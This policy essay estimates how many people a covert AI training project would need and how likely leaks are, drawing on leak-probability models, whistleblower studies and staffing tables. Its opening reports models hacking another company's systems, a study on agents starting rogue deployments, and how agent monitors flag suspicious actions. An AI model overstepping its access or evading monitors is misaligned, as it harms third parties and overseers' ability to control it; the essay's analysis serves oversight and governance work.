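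On the other hand, agents may do damage unasked, and that damage may reach other companies. OpenAI said in September that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A hacking victim has good reason to investigate the source of the attack and warn others. If the agents had belonged to a covert project, an investigation could have exposed it even if everyone involved had kept the secret.

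The people in charge might not know what their agents were doing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

Anthropic's monitoring gives some idea of how often agents attempt something suspicious. In August an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by the company's agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month, according to Mint. If all those decisions came from the 30,000 agents on the main platform, the monitor would block about 700 actions a month in a covert project with 1,000 agents that behaved the same way. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless, but even one that reached an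 outside system could cause a serious problem for the project.

A second monitor reads agents' records afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. At the same rate, a project with 1,000 agents would send one or two cases a week to a human reviewer. If the reviewer worked for the company's ordinary security team, they could discover the project. If the project reviewed its own agents, it would need more people to do it, and they would have to know what the agents were for.

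## How many of them would have to know

A project's technicians can do their jobs without knowing what it is hiding, but the people who review its agents' records probably can't. Most other jobs fall between these extremes, and how much a person in one of them learns depends on what the secret is.

### Who could work without knowing

A project inside an AI company is more likely to hide its model's capability or purpose than the fact that it is training one.

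A model's capabilities are hard to hide from the people who work on it. Engineers who watch a training run see how well the model predicts text, and evaluators measure its abilities directly. An engineer who serves the model can test it by asking it a hard question.

The model's purpose is less obvious to the people building it. Removing duplicate web pages and writing code for the chips are much the same work whether the model will serve the public or secretly serve one person. In the earlier estimate of a team advancing the frontier, 14 to 22 of the 38 to 70 people work on pretraining data and training software. Those 14 to 22 people could all know they were building a very capable model without knowing that somebody planned to misuse it.

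Some data would reveal the purpose. A labeller who spent a week rating how well a model obeyed one executive would wonder why. The computing bill shows a project's size but not its purpose, so finance staff and whoever allocates the chips could still not know it, unless a few employees were hiding the whole run from their own company.

| Role | Would learn how capable the model is | Would learn of a hidden purpose |
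|---|---|---|
| Builders, technicians and guards | No | No |
| Finance and chip allocation | Only the size of the project | Probably not |
| Data labellers | Sometimes | Only if their examples reveal it |
| Pretraining data | Partly | Probably not |
| Training software and watching the run | Yes | Probably not |
| Post-training | Yes | Those who train the relevant behaviour |
| Evaluation | Yes | Possibly, by discovering it |
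| Serving the model | Yes | Possibly, by discovering it |
| Reviewing agents' records | Yes | Probably |
| Project leaders | Yes | Yes |

(The table is a judgement and comes from no source.)

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) quotes the philosopher M Dentith's point that people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. That is true of much of this table, but people can find out without being told. An evaluator who discovered that a model favoured one person would probably take it for a bug and report it. Somebody would then have to explain why it shouldn't be fixed, and the evaluator would either join those who know or become suspicious. If nobody intervened, the evaluator's colleagues might train the behaviour out of the model.

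### How OpenAI restricts access

OpenAI already keeps some projects from most of its own staff. Gülen (2025), summarising a July 2025 Financial Times report, says that only designated team members could discuss o1 in shared offices while OpenAI was developing it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company calls this "tenting" and shares information about a project only with people it has "read into" that project.

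The reports don't give the number of people inside the o1 tent. It was presumably at least several dozen, judging by the length of the model's credits.

According to Gizmodo, French-Owen, an engineer who helped launch OpenAI's coding product Codex, said the company also had separate Slack workspaces with different levels of permission. He said engineers could not discuss their projects in detail outside the company.

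OpenAI introduced the stricter rules to stop corporate espionage, and nothing suggests that it was hiding o1's purpose from the people who built it. The case shows that a company can develop an important model without telling most of its staff. It is much weaker evidence that the people training a model can be kept unaware of its purpose.

Even fewer people need access to a model's weights, which a thief would have to copy to steal the model. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in the laboratories would not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. He expected the strictest security rules to affect only small groups. But people can use a model every day without being able to copy it, so far fewer people may have access to the weights than know what the model can do.

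### What silos cost

OpenAI restricted information about o1 to the people on the project, who could presumably still talk to each other. For even fewer people to know, a project would have to divide the training team itself, creating the kind of silo Lambert warns against. A post-training researcher who couldn't ask about the pretraining data might spend weeks on a fault that a colleague could have explained in a minute.

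During the GPT-4.5 run, several faults that looked unrelated came from one bug in PyTorch. If the team had been divided into compartments and each fault had gone to a different one, the engineers might never have noticed that fixing one fault fixed the others.

It is hard to measure how much dividing up information hurts a team's work, because AI companies don't publish comparisons of open and divided teams. The best-known anecdote comes from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman took over a group at Los Alamos that did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for. By his later account, the group had solved three problems in nine months. Once he had permission to tell them about the bomb, they worked through the night, invented better methods and solved nine problems in three months.

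This is a ninefold improvement, but the explanation may not have caused all of it, since the group also had a new manager and more practice by then. Still, the anecdote suggests that keeping staff unaware of a project's purpose can slow their work, even when that work looks routine. The benefit of telling them depends on their approving of the goal. Someone who objected to the bomb might have worked more slowly after hearing about it, or left.

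### Three historical cases

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a large project whose purpose most of its workers didn't know. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, including soldiers, administrators and builders. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned that they had been helping to make an atomic bomb when they heard the news about Hiroshima. A reliable count of those who knew earlier is hard to find, but they were clearly a small fraction of the total.

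People at Los Alamos could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues, and had to report contact with anyone outside their normal circles. Even so, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. Withholding that information from 100,000 other people didn't prevent the leak, because Fuchs needed it for his job.

The share of Manhattan Project staff who knew its purpose is a poor guide to a secret AI project. Many of the 129,000 workers built and ran new industrial plants, and a project inside an existing data centre wouldn't need them. Someone watching a dial at Oak Ridge had little chance of working out what the uranium was for, whereas an engineer can learn a lot about a model by typing a question into it. The government also had wartime powers. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural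 North Dakota today would work for a startup instead.

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme was closer in size to a compartment in an AI company. The country built six bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in 1993. Accounts usually put the weapons staff at a few hundred, but this figure is uncertain and depends on whether it includes the people who enriched the uranium. The programme seems to show that a few hundred people can keep a secret from the public for more than a decade. Foreign governments knew more, because a Soviet satellite had found a test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977.

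The South Africans chose a simple design based on an idea first used in 1945, so their work was more like retraining an old model than advancing the frontier. They also worked for a state with strong secrecy laws and couldn't easily take their skills to a competitor. Unlike a bomb, which can be useful as a threat while it sits in a vault, a model is useful only when it is running, and each new user or task creates another chance for somebody to notice it.

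The Nth Country Experiment involved even fewer people. In 1964 the laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. Three worked on it in all, and by 1967 they had produced a design that experts judged credible. The work took about three person-years.

This seems to support the idea that a tiny group can repeat something difficult once others have shown it works. But the physicists never built their bomb, so they needed no factory, plutonium or technicians. A comparable AI experiment would end with a written plan for a training run, before any chips failed or the loss (the measure of a model's errors) rose for no obvious reason. The physicists also weren't hiding from their employer, so their experience isn't evidence about leaks.

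### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that *N* people know a secret and that each has a probability *p* of leaking it during the project. If they decide independently, each keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. So

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The introduction applied this rule to groups of 20 and 200 people. The next table shows the results for three other groups, under two assumptions about how likely each person is to leak.

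| Witting staff | Each has a 0.1% chance of leaking | Each has a 1% chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 26% |
| 150 | 14% | 78% |
| 500 | 39% | over 99% |

(This is arithmetic. The two probabilities are assumptions.)

Reliability can matter more than headcount. In the table, 30 people who each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking are a bigger risk than 150 who each have a 0.1 per cent chance. *N* includes everyone who has ever known the secret. If ten of the 30 leave and ten new people replace them, 40 people know, and the chance of a leak rises from 26 to 33 per cent.

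### Where the leak rate comes from

The best-known estimate of *p* comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which tests whether alleged conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. In that paper, *p* is the chance that one person exposes the secret in one year, on purpose or by accident.

Grimes used three secrets that came out. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, about six years after it began. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, about 25 years after penicillin became an effective cure. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unscientific methods in the FBI's forensic laboratory about six years after he began complaining about them.

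Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to find the smallest *p* that would make this true. With *t* as the number of years, his formula is

*p* = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / *t*)^(1/*N*).

Grimes set *N* at 30,000 people for PRISM, 6,700 for Tuskegee and 500 for the FBI. PRISM gave the lowest leak rate, about one leak per 245,000 people per year, and the FBI case gave a rate 60 times as high. Grimes used the lowest rate to be as generous as possible to believers in conspiracies.

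If Grimes's estimate is right, a covert AI project would have almost nothing to fear from leaks. Grimes calculates that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent chance of exposure. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that a group of 100 would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure.

A good reason not to believe this is that the 30,000 people are the whole staff of the National Security Agency, and Grimes himself says that far fewer probably knew about PRISM. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. Overstating the headcount makes each person look less likely to leak than they were. This was the cautious choice for Grimes, because it made the conspiracies he doubted look more workable. For someone worried about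 a covert AI project, it errs in the wrong direction, because it makes small groups look much too safe from exposure.

We can repeat his calculation with smaller headcounts.

| Case | People assumed to know | Chance that each leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, all staff of the agency | 30,000 | 0.0004% |
| PRISM | 300 | 0.04% |
| PRISM | 30 | 0.4% |
| FBI, all forensic staff | 500 | 0.02% |
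| FBI, hair analysts only | 28 | 0.4% |

(The rows with 30,000 and 500 people are Grimes's. The rest is arithmetic with his formula. The 300 and 30 are illustrations of Robbins's point, and Grimes gives the figure of 28 analysts but does not use it.)

At 0.4 per cent a year, a group of 100 would reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in about nine years, not 7,327. Over a two-year project, each person's chance of leaking would be about 0.8 per cent, or 0.08 per cent if 300 people had known about PRISM. These figures are close to the 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent assumed in the earlier table, so those assumptions look reasonable, though three cases are too few to establish much more than that.

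### Other problems with the estimate

All three of the secrets Grimes used to estimate the leak rate came out. Hagen objects that nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so we can't know what share of all secrets leak. Leaving out the kept secrets makes leaks look too common, though the inflated headcounts have the opposite effect. Grimes accepts that his choice of cases might bias his estimate upward, but thinks the true leak rate is probably higher than the one he used.

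The cases also differ from each other. Researchers published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret in the usual sense, while Snowden had to take enormous risks to disclose what he knew. Robbins adds that all three cases are American and that none involves a group of 10 or 20 people, the size that matters most here.

Dentith objects that none of the three men who exposed these secrets had taken part in the conspiracy. Snowden discovered the surveillance, Whitehurst reported fraud by other people, and Buxtun learned about Tuskegee through his job at the Public Health Service. Hagen partly accepts this but replies that all three were still insiders in the institutions concerned. If unwitting colleagues can find out about a secret AI project and talk, the number of people who might expose it is larger than the number its leaders chose to tell.

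The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. In some of its graphs, the chance that a secret had come out fell as the people who knew it died. This is impossible, since a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction* and said his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. The journal's handling editor had also expected the conclusions to survive. Robbins replied in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that if such an error doesn't affect the conclusion, we should question the method.

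Even the corrected formula gives strange results for very large groups. It caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, which implies that a secret known to everyone on Earth would still have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. This cap has little effect for a group of 30 or 150 at the leak rates used here, so it matters more for a faked moon landing than for a covert AI project.

### Who becomes a whistleblower

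Grimes's method treats people as identical. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) instead examines who blows the whistle and why. It uses a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

At least 90 per cent of these people worked for the organisation they reported. About 80 per cent of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and at least a third of the whole sample were executives. So a secret is not necessarily safe with senior staff, who may have more to lose but also tend to know more.

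At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, and at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge. Money played a part in 27 per cent of cases, even though only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Whistleblowers have reason to present themselves as selfless, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case, but motives are still hard to establish from news reports and interviews.

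Only 20 to 33 per cent had been complicit in the wrongdoing, which fits Dentith's point about people who discover a secret without having joined in, but at least 90 per cent understood its general nature and extent. A person who knew only one small piece would have had much less to report. Compartments may therefore reduce leaks even if some people still become suspicious.

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent of the final ones went outside. Whistleblowers often made several attempts, so a formula that treats whistleblowing as a single event is too simple. Because many first reports were internal, leaders may also learn of an objection before the public does.

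Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 13 per cent received death threats. Social pressure was a deterrent in at least 47 per cent of cases, fear of retaliation in at least 43 per cent, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40 per cent. Beri and Baker expect social pressure to be strong in AI because people in the industry know each other so well.

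None of this gives us a value for *p*. The sample contains only people who came forward, succeeded and became well known, so we can't tell how many others knew and kept quiet. The 13 per cent figure for those who sought anonymity is especially likely to mislead, because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. The organisations were also large, with a median of about 38,000 employees, and a project with 30 witting staff who chose each other might behave quite differently.

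### Why leaks are not independent

The formula assumes that each person decides whether to leak independently of everyone else. Grimes kept this assumption in his 2021 follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. It is convenient, but people on the same project see the same events. Many of the staff might want to talk at once if the leaders did something shocking, or perhaps nobody would want to if all the staff believed in the project.

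This can change the answer a lot. Suppose a project has a 90 per cent chance of going smoothly, in which case each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking, and a 10 per cent chance of going badly wrong, in which case each person has a 9.1 per cent chance. Each person's average chance of leaking is still 1 per cent.

| Witting staff | Independent leaks | Leaks that depend on a shared event |
|---|---|---|
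| 30 | 26% | 12% |
| 150 | 78% | 23% |
| 500 | over 99% | 45% |

(This is arithmetic, and the probabilities are invented.)

With the same average, the chance of at least one leak is much lower, because the leaks are concentrated in a few bad cases, each of which may produce many. With 150 people, we would expect about 14 leaks if things went badly wrong, and 14 people telling the same story are harder to dismiss than one. The standard formula may therefore overstate the chance of a first leak without accounting for how quickly a project could collapse.

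Policy can also turn conspirators against each other. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a theoretical study of concealment in Britain's National Health Service, argues that rational conspirators recruit only as many people as they need, because each extra person makes discovery more likely. If the authorities offer amnesty, confessing becomes less risky, and the conspirators become the people most likely to expose the scheme. Competition authorities apply this idea by offering leniency to companies that confess to fixing prices.

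Rewards could have a similar effect. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. To put more people at risk if they lie, he proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly state that their organisation is doing no banned research. However, employees outside a secret compartment could make that statement honestly and still be wrong.

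In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes one of the easiest ways for states to start checking each other's AI projects, because the programmes need no new technology. They are unsure how well the programmes would work, since this depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. A project with ten carefully chosen members would be a difficult target, because the members would be few and probably loyal.

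### When a leak is not enough

Grimes's own cases suggest that one leak does not always expose a conspiracy, though he assumes it does. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they largely ignored him. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until Buxtun's disclosure ended it in 1972.

Hagen points out that a secret told to a partner or friend may go no further, or may become a rumour that few people take seriously. Even a public confession may not settle the matter, because false confessions are common enough to give people reason to doubt true ones. Lloyd Jowers said he had played a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King, and he implicated government agencies. A jury in a civil case accepted the claim, but the government rejected it and the press paid little attention. Hagen doesn't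 claim that Jowers was telling the truth.

We can add this to the formula. If the public believes each leak with probability *q*, the chance of at least one believed leak is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N*. Suppose that each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking and that the public believes one leak in four. The chance of exposure is then 7 per cent for 30 people, 31 per cent for 150 and 71 per cent for 500. (This is arithmetic. The one in four is invented.)

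One in four may be too low if an employee leaks internal messages or the model's answers. Purpose might be the hardest thing to prove, because the leaders could call a hidden loyalty a bug or say somebody had planted it as a test. An outsider without access to the model would struggle to show that they were lying.

A leak can come too late even if people believe it. The philosopher David Coady, whom Hagen discusses, argues that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their aim. When Beri and Baker could find an end date for continuing wrongdoing, it had typically lasted about three years. A covert project could finish its model and start using it long before three years had passed.

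## Estimates for four kinds of covert project

The estimates below cover four cases, which differ in what the project starts with and what it hides.

In a repeat run, an AI company retrains a model of the previous generation on its own cluster without telling most of its staff. In a company compartment, a group inside an AI company trains a model better than any the public knows about and hides how good it is. A newcomer is a new organisation with access to enough chips, probably rented, that hides its attempt to reach the frontier. A state project builds its own data centre, recruits its own team and hides both from other states.

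Scher's similar list of who might break a ban on AI research includes established AI companies and secret state projects, but also academics with few resources. He expects the academics to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach to AI, so the table has no column for them.

### The combined table

Each cell gives a low, a central and a high estimate, on the assumption that AI systems do little of the work.

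| | Repeat run | Company compartment | Newcomer | State project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core team | 6 / 7 / 8 | 15 / 19 / 28 | 15 / 25 / 40 | 15 / 25 / 40 |
| Other technical staff | 1 / 2 / 2 | 23 / 41 / 72 | 35 / 75 / 160 | 35 / 75 / 160 |
| Operators | 0 / 4 / 8 | 0 / 4 / 8 | 4 / 8 / 12 | 200 / 345 / 490 |
| Management and security | 2 / 4 / 8 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 5 / 15 / 40 | 30 / 100 / 300 |
| Total | 9 / 17 / 26 | 43 / 74 / 128 | 59 / 123 / 252 | 280 / 545 / 990 |
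| Witting | 9 / 17 / 26 | 37 / 65 / 128 | 59 / 123 / 252 | 65 / 150 / 350 |

(These are estimates and come from no source. Operators are people who keep the machines or the finished model running for this project alone, so the first three columns leave out technicians who would be looking after the cluster anyway. The table also leaves out builders.)

The likely range for each total is narrower than the table suggests, because a project would reach the low total only if it were lucky enough to match the low estimate in every row.

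The estimate for the repeat run is seven to ten people, the same as the earlier estimate for training. Nearly all of them are on the core team. Everyone involved knows the secret, because the secret is that the run is happening.

For the newcomer, the central estimate of 100 people for training is close to the 97 full-time equivalents estimated from Kimi K2's credits. The low estimate of 50 is about the size of the two Korean teams, so it is right only if those teams fell short of the frontier because they lacked chips, not people. All the staff are witting here too, because the organisation has no other models to explain their work.

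A newcomer also has to pay for its chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of the largest Llama 3.1 would cost about $441 million under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. A larger model could cost several billion. Spending this much makes a private organisation in a market economy easy to detect, so a newcomer could be discovered even if all 123 people kept quiet.

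I assume the state project's training team is the same size as the newcomer's, because I know of no reason a government would need fewer people. The whole training team and half of the managers and security staff know the secret. Most of the operators don't need to know it.

The figures in the state column may still be too low if the project houses its staff in a closed town, which would need cooks, doctors and teachers as well as engineers. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, China moves its best AI researchers into secure housing beside a new data centre at a nuclear power plant. Los Alamos had a school behind its fences, according to AI Frontiers.

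### Adding up the company compartment

The next table shows the full central estimate for the company compartment. The last column gives the number of people who would know if the secret were the model's purpose rather than its capability.

| Role | People | Of whom core team | Know how capable the model is | Know a hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall design | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Pretraining data | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
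| Training software | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Post-training | 26 | 1 | 26 | 5 |
| Evaluation and safety testing | 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Engineers on call | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Project leader and deputy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Executives who approve the project | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Chip allocation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security and review of agents' records | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 74 | 19 | 65 | 17 |

(These are estimates and come from no source.)

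The first five rows add up to 60 people. This is above the middle of the earlier range of 38 to 70, because the bottom of that range looked less reliable than the top. The high estimate instead uses 100 people, ten times the largest repeat team, following Lambert's rule of thumb. The high estimate for the core team is 28, the number of foundational contributors and leaders in o1's credits.

The difference between 65 and 17 is the most important result in the table. Keeping a model's capability secret means trusting nearly everyone who works on it, whereas about three-quarters of the same staff could help build a model without learning of a hidden purpose. The 17 is the least certain number, and it would be higher if the evaluators discovered the purpose on their own and discussed it with each other.

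### With AI doing part of the work

If supervising AI takes one-eighth of the labour it saves, a project would need about half of its training team with AI doing 58 per cent of the work, the rough guess for August 2026. It would need 30 per cent of the team if AI took over 80 per cent of the work.

| | Total, AI does little | Total, AI takes over 58% | Total, AI takes over 80% | Witting, AI takes over 58% |
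|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | 9 / 17 / 26 | 5 / 12 / 21 | 4 / 11 / 19 | 5 / 12 / 21 |
| Company compartment | 43 / 74 / 128 | 24 / 44 / 77 | 16 / 32 / 58 | 20 / 39 / 77 |
| Newcomer | 59 / 123 / 252 | 34 / 72 / 151 | 24 / 53 / 112 | 34 / 72 / 151 |
| State project | 280 / 545 / 990 | 255 / 494 / 889 | 245 / 475 / 850 | 40 / 99 / 249 |

(This is arithmetic from the estimates above and comes from no source. The reduction applies only to the core team and other technical staff.)

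I wouldn't put much weight on the lowest figures for the repeat run, because they leave two or three people to train the model, and those people would have to do the work AI does worst. The newcomer's figures may also be too low, because its AI agents would be weaker than those of the leading companies.

Automation barely shrinks the state project, because most of its staff run the data centre. But it cuts the number of witting people by a third, which could make the project noticeably harder to expose.

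A project is unlikely to run short of AI workers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough chips for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or roughly one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, assuming AI systems that are as good as experts and cost no more to run than today's. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Even a thousandth of that capacity would do the work of 20,000 researchers, far more than a few dozen people could direct closely.

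*AI 2027* plausibly describes what the remaining people would do. In its account of January 2027, each researcher at a fictional leading company manages a team of AI agents. The agents design and run experiments nearly as well as the best people, but they choose what to study only as well as a below-average scientist at the company. If things go roughly this way, a small project would keep the people with the best judgement and do without most of the others.

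### Which assumption matters most

We can test the estimate by starting with the company compartment's central total of 74 and changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | New total | New witting number |
|---|---|---|
| The project needs its own site for 500,000 chips | 419 | 65 |
| The model repeats a known one | 23 | 22 |
| AI takes over 80% of the training labour | 32 | 29 |
| AI takes over 58% | 44 | 39 |
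| The project has twice as long | 54 | 49 |
| The model has outside users | 90 | 17 |

(This is arithmetic and comes from no source. The row for outside users adds business and compliance staff in the same proportion as DeepSeek's September 2026 credits. The row for a longer project halves the technical staff outside the core team.)

The total number of people a project needs depends most on whether it owns a working cluster. A project without one needs about 345 more people, not counting the builders. Owning a cluster makes almost no difference to the number who know the secret, which depends most on how new the model is. A project that repeats a known model needs about a third as many people who know the secret as one that goes beyond the frontier.

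The operator figure is uncertain. When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, Gizmodo reported that the Texas data centre would employ 57 people. If that number covered the first two buildings, a site for 500,000 chips would need about 110 operators instead of 345. But the discussion below *Plan A* (2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a covert Chinese project, before allowing for the chance of detection. At Abilene's ratios, that many chips would need 600 to 1,500 operators, or fewer if later chips use less power.

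Splitting a site into smaller ones to make it less conspicuous would require more staff, because every site has to cover its own night shifts. Fifty sites with 10,000 chips each would need 20 to 25 operators per site, or 1,000 to 1,250 in all.

Outside users increase the total number of people involved but reduce the number who have to keep a secret. Once the public can use the model, its capability is no longer secret, and only the 17 people who know its purpose still have something to hide. But users may discover that purpose. A project that wants to hide its model's capability can't have outside users. That would be a serious problem if training the model depended on them, a possibility *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* allows for.

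Extending the project from one year to two reduces the number of witting people from 65 to 49, but it increases the total time in which they could leak from 65 person-years to 98.

A project with few chips may have no choice but to take longer. The AI Futures Project estimates that having a tenth of the computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower (80 per cent interval 3.5 to 8). Suppose the same were true of a state project with 150 witting staff, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year. The chance of at least one leak would be 14 per cent for a one-year project and 59 per cent for a six-year one. (The leak rate is an assumption, and the percentages are arithmetic.)

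### Why a bare minimum is fragile

Imagine a 40-day repeat run with seven core staff, two of whom are engineers who maintain the training software. Twenty days in, one of the two engineers has a serious accident. A week later, the model's errors suddenly rise. The remaining engineer doesn't know her colleague's half of the code well, and she is also one of the five people taking turns to watch the run. She can restart from the last saved copy of the model, but the errors rise again at the same point.

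In an ordinary project, someone on another team could help. In a covert project, the leader must either wait while expensive chips sit idle or bring in another engineer, who then learns the secret. A newcomer organization would be worse off, because it has no other teams to ask and would have to recruit a stranger mid-run.

Accidents like this are not especially unlikely. If each of the seven has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out during the project, the chance of losing at least one is 30 per cent. If each had a stand-in who could take over, the project would stall only if both people in a pair dropped out, and the chance of that happening to any of the seven pairs is under 2 per cent. (The 5 per cent is invented.)

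Adding seven stand-ins, all of them witting, would raise the central estimate for the repeat run from 17 people to 24. A sensible leader might well accept that increase, so a careful company's team would probably be closer to the high estimate of 26 than to the low estimate of nine. Larger teams need fewer stand-ins, because several people already do similar work.

### Comparison with published guesses

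I have found no published estimate of the whole staff of a covert AI project. *Plan A* discusses such projects but measures them in chips. It says that members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and that a lot of uncertainty remains. The other published numbers differ mostly because they count different groups of people.

The "few dozen" people in Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* are only those checking the newest systems, such as members of OpenAI's Preparedness team and its former Superalignment team. The company compartment has nine people for this, so the two estimates conflict. But Kokotajlo was predicting what a company would do, while nine is closer to the minimum it would need. Replacing the nine with three dozen would raise the compartment's total from 74 to 101, which is still within the range.

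He also expects that AI will let a secret project involve fewer people than Dragonfly or Maven did. Dragonfly was Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, and Maven was its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Both became public in 2018.

Scher and colleagues write that the people critical to frontier development probably number "in the hundreds". They mean the whole world, and the only source they give is Luan's estimate of "sub-150". This fits the table fairly well. If six companies each had a core team of 19 to 28, there would be 114 to 168 such people in total. (This is arithmetic, and the six is an assumption.)

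*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) refers to "hundreds to thousands of experts" who could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. Scher's later paper estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. Both figures describe a talent pool, so they don't contradict a team of 74. But the size of the pool matters a great deal to a newcomer, because its 100 training staff would be two-thirds of a pool of 150 but only 1% of a pool of 10,000.

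### What would show the table wrong

The easiest way to refute the table's estimates would be to find a smaller team that had done the same work. If 20 people at a new company trained a model that matched the best available on independent tests, without relying heavily on AI agents, the low estimate of 59 people for a newcomer would be far too high. No team that small has publicly tried this with enough chips.

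A large team would be much weaker evidence. If OpenAI disclosed that 300 people had been inside the o1 tent, that wouldn't show it needed them all. An estimate could be shown to be too low only if a company with plenty of chips had tried to manage with fewer people and failed, and companies rarely announce such failures. Interconnects calls the structure of the leading training teams "a closely guarded secret".

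Other parts of these estimates are easier to check. A payroll count at Abilene would settle whether a large site needs 0.5 or 1.2 people per megawatt, or far fewer. Tracking how much of Anthropic's research falls into AL5, its category for work with no human involvement, would test the automation figures. If that share became large, supervision would take less than an eighth of the labour saved, and even the column for 80 per cent automation would overstate how many people a compartment needs.

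## Excluding objectors and the expertise it costs

The totals for the four projects hold only if everybody the leaders want agrees to join, and some of those people may be objectors. Let *M* be the size of the talent pool, *a* the share of it that would do the work knowing what it was for, and *N* the number of informed people the project needs. The project is possible only if

*a* × *M* ≥ *N*.

If a job takes 30 people and 150 are able to do it, at least 20 per cent of the 150 must be willing. If each person had a 20 per cent chance of being willing, the leaders would have only slightly better than even odds of finding 30. They would also have to accept nearly everyone who was willing, regardless of skill. Unwitting staff don't count towards *N*, because nobody asks for their consent.

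### How many people could do the work

Luan's "sub-150" is the smallest serious estimate of *M*, and it covers only people he would trust to lead. He told Heath that another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of the 150, and that the total was probably under 1,000. The company compartment has a core team of 19 and 41 other technical staff. If it could recruit worldwide, about 13 per cent of Luan's leaders and 8 per cent of the other 500 would have to be willing to join.

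Scher and colleagues' estimate of 5,000 technical staff may already be too low. If we replace their Gemini 1.5 count with the 3,000 people listed in *Gemini 2.5*, and DeepSeek's 199 with the 591 on its latest list, the published counts for the six companies add up to about 4,965 before we include anyone from Anthropic or xAI. But Google's figure includes operations staff, so many of the people it counts couldn't do the work of a training team.

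Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. Counts this wide make the condition above trivial to meet, but they are little help in judging who could do the hardest jobs, because adding 65,000 less skilled people to the pool would hardly change who the best 30 were.

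Some capable researchers work at consultancies, where few recruiters would look. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, searched for researchers at 403 consultancies that offer machine-learning services. They estimated that about 1,121 of the 3.27 million employees had strong research skills, with an 80 per cent interval of 252 to 3,165. They also gave eight firms a three-day research task, and three scored over 90 per cent. Even the good firms preferred someone outside the firm to set the research direction. This fits Luan's view that contributors need experienced people around them, so the consultancies probably add more to his 500 than to his 150.

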